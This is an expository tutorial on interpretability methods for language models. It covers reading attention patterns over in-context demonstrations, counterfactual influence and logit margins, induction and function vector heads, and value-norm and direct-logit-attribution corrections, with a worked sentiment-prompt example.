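# Reading attention patterns over in-context examples to find which earlier tokens drive a prediction

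## What an attention pattern is and what it means for a token to drive a prediction

An attention pattern is a table of weights for one attention head, a component of a language model. For each position in a text, the weights show how much the head drew from each earlier position. When a model answers a question after a few worked examples, researchers use these weights to see which examples, and which words in them, may have supplied information to the answer. The weights don't show whether that information changed the answer. To find that out, researchers have to change a word, or block the model's access to it, and measure the effect on the output.

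Attention heads are part of the transformer, the design used by most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Later transformers could pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, in which the prompt contains several instances of one task, from a broad sense, in which a model predicts later tokens of a long text better than early ones. Reading attention over worked examples concerns the narrow sense.

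### A prompt with two labelled reviews

The prompt below contains two demonstrations, each made of an input and its answer, and then a test item without an answer.

```
Review: The plot was dull.
Sentiment: negative
Review: I loved every scene.
Sentiment: positive
Review: The acting was superb.
Sentiment:
```

Before a model processes this text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The pieces don't always match the meaningful parts of a word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the Llama-2-7b tokenizer splits into four pieces, none of them "north" or "east". To keep the arithmetic simple, each word, punctuation mark and line break counts as one token here, so the prompt has 34 positions. The label tokens "negative" and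 "positive" are at positions 11 and 23. The final colon, at position 34, is the answer position, from which the model predicts the next token.

A competent model will answer "positive", but it could do so in several ways. It might rely on associations from training with the word "superb" and use the demonstrations only for the answer format. It might instead match the third review to the second and reuse its label, or repeat the most recent label. All of these methods give the same answer, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used.

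### The residual stream

A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at a position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step that layer $\ell$ makes as

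$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, while the attention part brings in information from other positions. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the answer position and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

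Everything the answer position holds about the two demonstrations must therefore have arrived through attention. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Sightline*, a tool that traces which inputs to a model reach its output. They prove that, in models that generate text from left to right, small changes to a piece of the prompt have no effect on the output if no later position attends to that piece. The theorem does not cover hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers. State-space layers also move information between positions, but attention patterns do not show this movement.

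### How a head computes its weights

Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to produce three vectors. The query sets what a reading position looks for, the key sets what a position offers for matching, and the value is what the position passes on. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $i$ is

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)} \qquad \text{for } i \le t$$

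where $q_t$ is the query, $k_i$ the key and $d$ the number of entries in each. The dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$ is large when query and key point in similar directions. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum is the softmax again, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1.

The condition $i \le t$ is the causal mask. The model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get zero weight. In the sentiment prompt, the label "negative" at position 11 therefore cannot draw on the second review. The answer position comes last, so it can draw on the whole prompt.

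Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep the scores from becoming extreme when the vectors have many entries. If the entries of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$.

Take one head at the answer position, and suppose that only three positions have scores high enough to matter.

| Position read | Score | Exponential | Weight |
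|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" (23) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| "negative" (11) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| final colon (34) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. With vectors of 64 entries, the size in the original transformer, these scores are dot products of 16, 8 and 0 divided by 8. Without that division, "positive" would get more than 99.9% of the weight.

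The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} v_i$$

Suppose that each value has only two entries and that $W_O$ leaves them unchanged. Suppose also that the first entry of the output raises the score of the answer "positive" and the second raises the score of "negative". Let the value be (1, 0) at position 23, (0, 1) at position 11, and (0, 0) at the colon. The head then adds (0.67, 0.24) to the residual stream, which favours "positive".

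If we set the value at position 23 to (0, 0) and leave the keys alone, the weights stay the same, with two thirds on "positive", but the head now adds (0, 0.24) and favours "negative". An attention pattern shows only where a head draws information from, which the queries and keys determine. The value and output matrices determine what the head moves, a separation that Elhage and colleagues stress.

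Even with a value of zero, the token at position 23 affects the prediction because it takes attention weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. Removing it leaves scores of 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the push towards "negative" triples.

### Why one prompt yields hundreds of patterns

A transformer layer contains many heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the same residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads per layer because a single head has to average over everything it attends to. Each head has its own matrices, so it has its own pattern. The open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so a single run over the sentiment prompt produces 1,152 patterns. The mask leaves 595 weights in each pattern, or 685,440 across the whole model. Of these, 39,168 are in the rows for the answer position.

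Heads also differ in what they do. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that came after it. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave the model Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. Head 4 in layer 19 put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the three distances the model mentioned in its answer. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 put high weights on parts of the report with no apparent connection to the question. Averaging such heads mixes the informative weights with the rest, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that in some settings these averages were quite inaccurate as a guide to what influenced the output.

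### What a position stands for in a deep layer

In the first layer, a weight of 0.67 on position 23 can be read roughly as attention to the word "positive", because the residual stream there contains little besides the token's own initial vector. In later layers, each position has already absorbed information from the positions before it. By layer 20, position 23 may carry something like "a review with *loved* in it got the label *positive*".

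Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much of this mixing occurs in BERT, an older model in which each position attends both backwards and forwards. They used gradients, which measure how sensitive a vector is to small changes in each input token. A token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Although most of a last-layer vector typically came from other tokens, a simple learned mapping could recover the original token from it at 93% of positions.

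In left-to-right models, some positions lose information even about their own token. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict nearby tokens from the vector at one position in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped quickly in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens while it builds a representation of the whole word.

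The mixing affects what a deep head passes on because a standard transformer computes values from the residual stream. In these models, which are the ones most researchers study, a deep value can carry a good deal of context. Computing values this way is a design choice. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models in which the last third of the layers look up each value from the token's identity alone, and these models predicted held-out text slightly better than standard ones.

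Information can also travel in stages. A head in an early layer may copy something from "loved" to position 23, and a later head may move it from there to the answer position. The answer position's row in the later head then shows weight on the label and none on "loved". Xu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the direct, single-step route from a piece of the prompt to the predicting position accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing that piece. The answer position's rows are therefore a sensible place to start, though they miss a sizeable share of the effect.

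### What it means to drive a prediction

A token drives a prediction if changing the token, or changing the model's access to it, changes the score of the answer. This definition is counterfactual because it compares the actual run with an altered one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence similarly, as the effect that removing a token would have on what the model generates.

In the sentiment prompt, a researcher could replace "positive" at position 23 with "negative", or delete the second demonstration. They could also use attention blocking, which leaves the text intact but prevents the answer position from attending to position 23. Replacing the label tests whether its content affects the answer by any route, while blocking tests only the routes that the researcher has closed. In each case the effect can be larger or smaller, and it is specific to one prompt and one answer.

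Whether a head attended to a token is a fact about a single run, and a token can easily receive high attention without having any influence. Xu and colleagues proved that for any attention pattern, even one that puts almost all its weight on a single position, there are heads with that pattern whose output does not respond to small changes at that position. In their opening example, a computer program called a language model with a prompt that contained a query and a delimiter. The predicting positions attended to both, but only the query affected the output.

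A token can also receive very little weight and still be decisive. A token's content sets its key as well as its value, so changing the token can change how much attention it gets. Xu and colleagues constructed a head that gives one token a weight of about two billionths, yet changing that token would draw nearly all the attention to it and flip the answer. They found nothing so extreme in their data from Qwen3-8B. In all 11,746 cases they examined where part of a prompt visibly shaped the output, at least 11 heads gave that part a weight of 0.01 or more. A near-zero weight in every head would therefore be decent evidence, though not proof, that a token did not matter. A high weight in a few heads is much weaker evidence that it did, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about how much such weights explain.

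### The logit margin

A counterfactual test needs a number to track. For a choice between two answers, the usual one is the logit margin, the difference between their scores:

$$m = z_{\text{positive}} - z_{\text{negative}} = \log p_{\text{positive}} - \log p_{\text{negative}}$$

Here $z$ is a logit and $p$ a probability. The two forms are equal because the softmax's normalizing sum is the same for both tokens and cancels in the difference. When an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities, and only the second form applies. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of this kind to compare an answer copied from a demonstration with one that follows a rule in the prompt.

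Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.15. The margin is log 4, or about 1.39 in natural-log units (nats). If replacing the label at position 23 brings both probabilities to 0.30, the margin falls to 0, and the effect of the replacement is −1.39.

When a model is nearly certain, the margin shows the effect of an intervention more clearly than the probability of the answer does. If "positive" and "negative" are the only possible answers and an intervention lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.999 to 0.99, its log-probability falls by only 0.009, but the margin falls from 6.9 to 4.6. Such confidence is common. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B assigned less than 1% of the probability to other tokens for one in five outputs in their data.

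A rise in the margin doesn't show whether the right answer's score went up, its rival's score went down, or both, as *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) points out. In its experiments on words that a prompt redefines, several interventions on the model's internal states lowered the score of the familiar but wrong answer, but only some of them restored the margin. The interventions differed mainly in how they affected the right answer's score. It therefore helps to record both logits. It also helps to record the top-ranked token, since a third answer can overtake both candidates while the margin stays the same.

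Duplicated content causes a different problem. If the sentiment prompt had contained two positive reviews, either label might have been enough, and removing one might not have changed the margin. Xu and colleagues tested this by placing copies of the same content in prompts. Removing one piece at a time was then poor at distinguishing the pieces that mattered from those that did not, scoring between 54.0 and 68.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. An unchanged margin after one removal does not show that the token was irrelevant, so the researcher has to remove the copies together.

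### Which models allow this work

Reading attention weights and blocking attention both require access to the model's internals. Anyone with suitable hardware can do both on a model whose parameters are public, as Yang and colleagues did with models from the Pythia, OLMo, Qwen and Gemma families. Public interfaces to closed models return text and sometimes token probabilities, but no attention weights. Users can still edit the prompt and compare the answers, which tests whether a token drives a prediction but doesn't show how its influence reaches the prediction.

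Xu and colleagues propose a workaround in which a researcher gives an open model the prompt and recorded output of a closed model, then reads the open model's attention. In their tests, this identified the inputs that reached the output about as accurately as reading the original model's attention did. The original models were open ones that they treated as closed, because the comparison required both models' weights. The method predicts which parts of a prompt a closed model used, but the attention patterns it produces are the open model's.

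## Extracting attention weights and choosing which heads to read

Even with an open model, the software usually doesn't keep the attention weights. The basic way to run a head is to calculate its whole attention pattern, store it in memory, and then average the values. Hugging Face's guide *Attention backends* describes this storage as a bottleneck that slows models down. Faster implementations, called fused kernels, rearrange the arithmetic to get the same output without storing the pattern. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* function returns the attention output but not the weights.

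### Reading the row at the answer position

A researcher therefore has to load the model in its basic mode, which Hugging Face's software calls "eager", and request the weights:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")
output = model(**tokens, output_attentions=True)
row = output.attentions[layer][0, head, -1]
```

The last line takes the final row of one head's pattern, which holds 34 weights for the sentiment prompt. Python counts from 0, so the label at position 23 is `row[22]`. Some tokenizers insert a start marker before the text, which shifts every position by one. Printing each token beside its weight shows whether either of these has put an index off by one. The weights in the row should sum to 1.

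TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, returns the logits and all internal activations from a single run. In the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, the attention patterns have names such as `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`. Newer versions use different names by default but have a compatibility mode that supports the old ones.

If an answer has several tokens, the model predicts each one from a different position. If the tokenizer split "positive" into two pieces, for example, the model would predict the first piece from the final colon and the second from the position of the first piece, so the researcher would need the attention rows for both positions.

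The storage needed for full attention patterns grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a 10,000-token prompt, the patterns of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would take about 230 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The rows for the answer position alone would take about 23 megabytes, so for long prompts it makes sense to save only those rows after each layer and discard the rest.

### Adding up the weights by span

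Even for the short sentiment prompt, the 39,168 weights at the answer position are too many to read one by one. Researchers usually divide the prompt into spans, such as the instruction, the demonstration inputs, the label tokens, the separators and the test item. For each head, they then add up the weights in each span:

$$S_h(s) = \sum_{i \in s} a^{(h)}_{Ti}$$

Here $s$ is the set of positions in the span, $h$ is the head and $T$ is the answer position. The table shows the sums for the example head that put two thirds of its weight on "positive" and for a head that spreads its weight evenly. The prompt has no instruction, and the separators are the line breaks and the repeated words "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

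| Span | Tokens | Even spread | Example head |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Demonstration inputs | 10 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Label "negative" | 1 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Label "positive" | 1 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Separators | 15 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Test item | 5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Answer position | 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The first token has its own row because many heads give it a large weight regardless of which token it is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Grouping it with the separators would make the separators look important.

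Long spans collect more weight because they contain more tokens. For example, the head that spreads its attention evenly gives 44% of its weight to the separators and 3% to each label. One correction is to divide each span's total weight by its share of the prompt's tokens. Every span then scores 1 for that head, and the label "positive" scores about 23 for the example head.

Tokenisation also affects a label's total attention weight. Suppose the tokeniser splits "positive" into two pieces, each with the same score, 2, that the whole word had. The pieces enter the softmax separately, so the label's total weight rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and the weight on "negative" falls from 0.24 to 0.15, even though the head scores both labels as before. Dividing by the number of tokens can introduce the opposite error. If the head attends only to the last piece, where a model often gathers information about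 the whole word, averaging halves the weight that matters. The simplest solution is to choose labels with the same number of tokens.

Tokenizers can also merge a full stop with the line break after it, so that one token contains parts of both an input and a separator. The researcher has to assign such tokens to one of the two spans, using the same rule for every prompt.

### What an average over heads hides

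Averaging the span sums over all heads to get one number per span can hide what a few heads do. If 10 of Qwen3-8B's heads behave like the example head on the sentiment prompt, and each of the other 1,142 puts 0.60 on the first token and 0.01 on each label, the averages are 0.59 for the first token, 0.016 for "positive" and 0.012 for "negative". Each label gets less than the 0.029 it would get from an even spread, although ten heads put nearly all their weight on the two labels. If those ten heads swapped their weights on the labels, each label's average would change by only 0.004.

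Attention averaged over heads can still differ between two sets of prompts. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is always yes. For false claims, they measured how much of the last prompt token's attention fell on the claim, averaged over every head and layer. The share was higher for questions the models answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine models. Longer claims might attract more attention, so they adjusted for claim length in tokens, and the difference remained significant in the same nine.

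The researchers could not tell from the average which heads were responsible, and they reduced attention to the claim in every layer at once. This clearly improved accuracy for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 73.9% to 82.4%.

### How an induction head finds a label

Induction heads are the best understood of the heads that read from earlier examples. Each one depends on a head in an earlier layer. On the sentiment prompt, the two would work together as follows.

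1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token. Position 11, which holds "negative", now also carries the information that a colon came before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 34 from the current token, which is a colon. The query matches the keys of positions that follow an earlier colon, so those positions get high weights. This step is called prefix matching.
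3. The value and output matrices raise the score of whichever token the head attended to. This step is called copying.

Five earlier tokens follow a colon ("The", "negative", "I", "positive" and "The" again), so a head that matched only the colon would divide its weight among all five. Olsson and colleagues often found induction heads that match several preceding tokens at once. A head that matched both "Sentiment" and the colon would attend only to the two labels. This would explain why the answer position reads from the labels, but the match would not favor "positive" over "negative".

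The circuit normally needs two layers because a head compares only the vectors at two positions. Position 11 can't match on the colon before it unless a head in an earlier layer has copied that information to position 11. Olsson and colleagues tested this by training models in which each key was a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys. With this change, one-layer models developed the kind of in-context learning they otherwise lacked.

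Some models appear to use a different circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that finds previous copies of the current token and records their positions. The induction head then attends one position later.

### The induction score

To identify induction heads, researchers run the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. The order is arbitrary, so a head can't find the next token by looking for a plausible continuation. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the induction score for a sequence of $N$ tokens as

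$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{t,\,t-N+1}$$

This is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same word in the first copy. For example, with $N = 4$, the sequence could be "cup tin oak fig cup tin oak fig".

| Reading position | Token that came next in the first copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" (5) | "tin" (2) | 0.80 |
| "tin" (6) | "oak" (3) | 0.70 |
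| "oak" (7) | "fig" (4) | 0.90 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 0. A head that spread its weight evenly would score 0.17, because it would give these positions weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7. With the 1,000-token sequences that Bajaj and colleagues used, the same head would score about 0.0007, so scores from sequences of very different lengths are hard to compare.

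The induction score measures only prefix matching. Olsson and colleagues scored copying separately, using direct logit attribution, which passes each head's output directly through the model's final layer. They measured how much the head raised the logit of the token it attended to, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. On text in several languages, this head attended to the matching word in an earlier translation, but it often didn't raise the right word's logit directly. Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers had to process the head's output first.

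### Choosing between several matches

A standard induction score doesn't measure which of two earlier matches a head attends to, because each random token has only one successor in the first copy. In the sentiment prompt, however, the task is only to choose between "negative" and "positive".

Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that could pick out earlier examples of the same category as the current one. They gave a large model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number stood for the line's category, which depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. From the colon of a new line, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines of the same category. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the new line but belonged to another category.

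*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studied this ability in three Qwen2.5 models. Its sequences consisted of blocks that contained the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the first block and "b" in the second, so a head has to identify the block before it can attend to the right successor. Every model had adaptive induction heads, mostly in later layers, that learned to do this as the sequence went on, while static induction heads in earlier layers did not.

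They found a similar difference in ordinary text. One prompt described visits to the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then mentioned the Alamo again and stopped after "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 3 in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 3 in layer 2 attended about equally to both.

The adaptive heads rely on earlier heads for information about context. In the same model, Saanum and colleagues removed a layer 13 head that attended to the previous token at every position. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it lost almost all of its ability to pick the ones from the right block. The earlier head seems to have supplied more than the identity of one preceding token. Fully explaining which tokens an adaptive head attends to therefore requires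 including the heads that feed it.

### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. They used "in-context learning" in the broad sense and measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next, so a larger drop from the 50th to the 500th token means the model makes better use of earlier text.

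In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. For large models, this coincidence was their main evidence, and they acknowledged that it could have another cause. For instance, models might have learned in that period to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful circuits.

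Olsson and colleagues got their causal evidence from small models and did not remove heads from their large ones. To remove a head, they ran the model once to record its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns held fixed and that head's output set to zero. In the models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In the models that also had feed-forward layers, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning too, but they considered the results only suggestive that these heads were the main mechanism.

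Holding the patterns fixed also limits what this test can detect. A previous-token head matters because it helps set the induction head's attention pattern. Removing the previous-token head while holding that pattern fixed leaves this part of its effect out of the result.

### How researchers find function vector heads

Copying can't explain how a model completes "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", because the answer "dirty" isn't in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looks for heads that pass information about the task to later parts of the model. It uses causal mediation analysis to test whether one head's output can restore the model's ability to do a task that the prompt no longer shows.

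They first ran the model on many prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the answer position. They then shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that "hot" might lead to "small" and "big" to "cold". Finally, they ran the model on the shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average $\bar{a}$ from the intact prompts. The head's indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

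$$\text{effect} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head output set to } \bar{a}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged the effect over prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the highest values.

Todd and colleagues kept ten of GPT-J's 448 heads, most of them in the early-middle layers. At the answer position, these heads attended mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. Induction heads would produce a similar pattern on such prompts, but some of the ten didn't behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens. Adding up the ten heads' average outputs on a task gives a function vector for that task. Adding this vector to GPT-J's residual stream on prompts without demonstrations raised average accuracy on six tasks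 from 5.5% to 57.5%.

Averaging a head's output across all the prompts for a task preserves what the outputs have in common and blurs whatever is specific to one prompt. If a head copies "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next, its average output is a mixture of the two, and the head may get a low score even if it determines both answers.

### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by its induction score and by its function vector score, then took the top 2% of each list. The lists had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores were still related, since in most models function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile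 for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vector score.

One study tested which heads mattered by replacing the outputs of chosen heads with their average outputs and measuring accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. Removing function vector heads this way reduced accuracy the most, followed by induction heads and then random heads.

Some of the heads they removed had high scores of both kinds, so they repeated the experiment, removing heads of each kind while preserving the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head had similar effects. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that earlier studies, including one by Crosbie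 and Shutova in 2024, may have credited induction heads with effects that came from heads with high scores of both kinds.

Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from differences in how in-context learning is measured. Yin and Steinhardt also measured the change in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

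The main result is an average over 19 tasks. In tasks such as antonyms or country capitals, the answer usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. The result is therefore strong evidence about such tasks but weaker evidence about prompts like the sentiment example, which already contain the answer.

Induction heads matter more when the task is to repeat a sequence. Bajaj and colleagues gave several models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 words in random order, followed by one word repeated from the middle of the list. Most of the models gave their highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the probability of that word was 4.3% after they removed the head with the highest induction score and 1.4% after they removed the top 100. Removing 100 random heads raised this probability in nearly all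 the models. Bajaj and colleagues also asked Llama and Qwen models to reproduce lists of letters after seeing examples of the task, and removing induction heads again did more harm than removing random ones.

### Heads that change type during training

A head's type can change as the model trains. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints saved during training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early on, and those scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

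Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. This doesn't account for function vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether function vector heads perform both functions at once, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. In that case, function vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them still reduced accuracy considerably. Anyone comparing checkpoints should score the heads again at each one, because the same head may do something different at a later checkpoint.

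### Selecting heads by pattern, contribution or effect

Selecting heads by their attention pattern, using either an induction score or the weight on a span such as the label tokens, takes the least compute because a single run gives the weights for every head. But the pattern doesn't show what a head does with the tokens it attends to. The Llama-3.1-8B models that Bajaj and colleagues tested had higher average induction scores than the Qwen2.5-7B models, yet they showed almost no preference for the word that came next in the list. Removing the 100 heads with the highest scores from the instruction-tuned Llama left the probability of that word nearly unchanged, at about 0.06%.

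Selecting heads by their contribution to the answer means measuring how much each head's output directly raises the answer's logit relative to its rivals. This also takes only one run, and it excludes heads that attend to a label without promoting it. However, it misses heads that act through later layers, such as previous-token heads, and it may underrate function vector heads. Todd and colleagues found that adding a function vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector works by triggering further computation rather than by raising the answer's logit directly.

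Removing a head is the most direct test of whether it matters, but testing every head in Qwen3-8B takes 1,152 runs per prompt. Removing heads one at a time can also miss heads that do the same job, just as removing one of two positive reviews might not change the margin. Testing every pair would take more than 660,000 runs.

Ranking heads by causal effect can also miss heads that carry relevant information. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven relations, including antonyms and translation, as open-ended questions in two languages and as multiple-choice questions. They ranked the heads in four models by indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had, and then by how similar each head's outputs were across prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. In each model, the top 20 heads from the two rankings had at most four in common.

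The heads with large effects carried a good deal of information about format. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-70B with a prompt that ended in "salty" and could call for either an antonym or a French translation. Adding a function vector for antonyms from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but the corresponding vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A vector from the heads with consistent outputs, also taken from multiple-choice prompts, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. These heads therefore carried usable information about the relation, although they ranked low by causal effect.

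With any method, researchers should select heads on different prompts from the ones they use to test them. In a model with more than a thousand heads, some will put a high weight on "positive" in any single prompt by chance. Yin and Steinhardt calculated function vector scores on 26 tasks and used 19 others to measure the effect of removing heads. For the sentiment prompt, a researcher could first select heads that attend to the matching label across a few hundred other reviews, with the labels in varying order, and then read those heads' weights at position 34.

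## Correcting attention weights for what each token contributes

A head's effect on the answer depends on both its attention weights and the values it reads, so ranking tokens by weight alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a head at the answer position of the sentiment prompt puts most of its weight on the first token and splits the rest between the two labels. Suppose we also know how far each token's value would move the logit margin between "positive" and "negative" if the head gave that token a weight of 1.

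| Token | Weight | Effect on the margin per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | +0.01 | +0.007 |
| "negative" | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| "positive" | 0.10 | +3 | +0.30 |

A token's contribution is its attention weight times its effect. "Positive" gets the least weight, a seventh of the first token's, but contributes more than 40 times as much as the first token. The head raises the margin by 0.207, and almost all of the push towards "positive" comes from that token. From the weights alone, we would wrongly conclude that the head makes little use of the demonstrations and promotes "negative" over "positive".

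### Weighting by the length of the value

A simple correction is to multiply each weight by the length, or norm, of the vector that the head passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this measure. A head's output is a sum with one term for each token, so each term has its own length:

$$n_i = a_{Ti}\,\lVert W_O v_i \rVert$$

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this method to BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that BERT's heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two passages, but that changing those weights did not affect its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors from this marker were short, so it contributed little despite its weight. The more weight a head gave the marker, the shorter the vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared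 with −0.06 for ordinary words. Rarer words also had longer vectors, while the weights showed no relation to word frequency.

Computing the norm takes only one run and some extra matrix multiplication, and the researcher doesn't have to choose candidate answers. But the norm has no sign, and it includes directions unrelated to the answer. Suppose the vectors in the example have lengths 0.1, 4 and 3, in units where a vector of length 1 can move the margin by at most 1. The corrected scores are then 0.07 for the first token, 0.80 for "negative" and 0.30 for "positive". The method rightly discounts the first token, but it ranks "negative" first because its vector is long, even though most of that length is in directions that don't change the margin. Later layers may still use those directions.

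### Splitting the margin by source token

Direct logit attribution keeps the sign and counts only what bears on the chosen answers. Olsson and colleagues used it to score whole heads for copying, but the same calculation works for each token that a head reads:

$$c_i = \frac{a_{Ti}\,(W_O v_i)\cdot(u_{\text{positive}} - u_{\text{negative}})}{s}$$

Here $u$ is the vector the model's final matrix uses to score a candidate answer, and $s$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream at the answer position. The researcher takes $s$ from the actual run and holds it fixed. The last column of the table above shows contributions computed this way.

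Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is the total of the contributions from all heads and tokens, the feed-forward layers, the initial vector and any constant terms. For Qwen3-8B and the sentiment prompt, the heads' contributions are 39,168 signed numbers in the same units as the margin. The researcher can compute them all from one run if they save the values as well as the attention weights.

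When applied to single tokens, the method still misses effects that pass through later layers. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although removing a token would change the weights on the others. Finally, it assigns credit to positions, and in deep layers a position may also hold information from earlier words.

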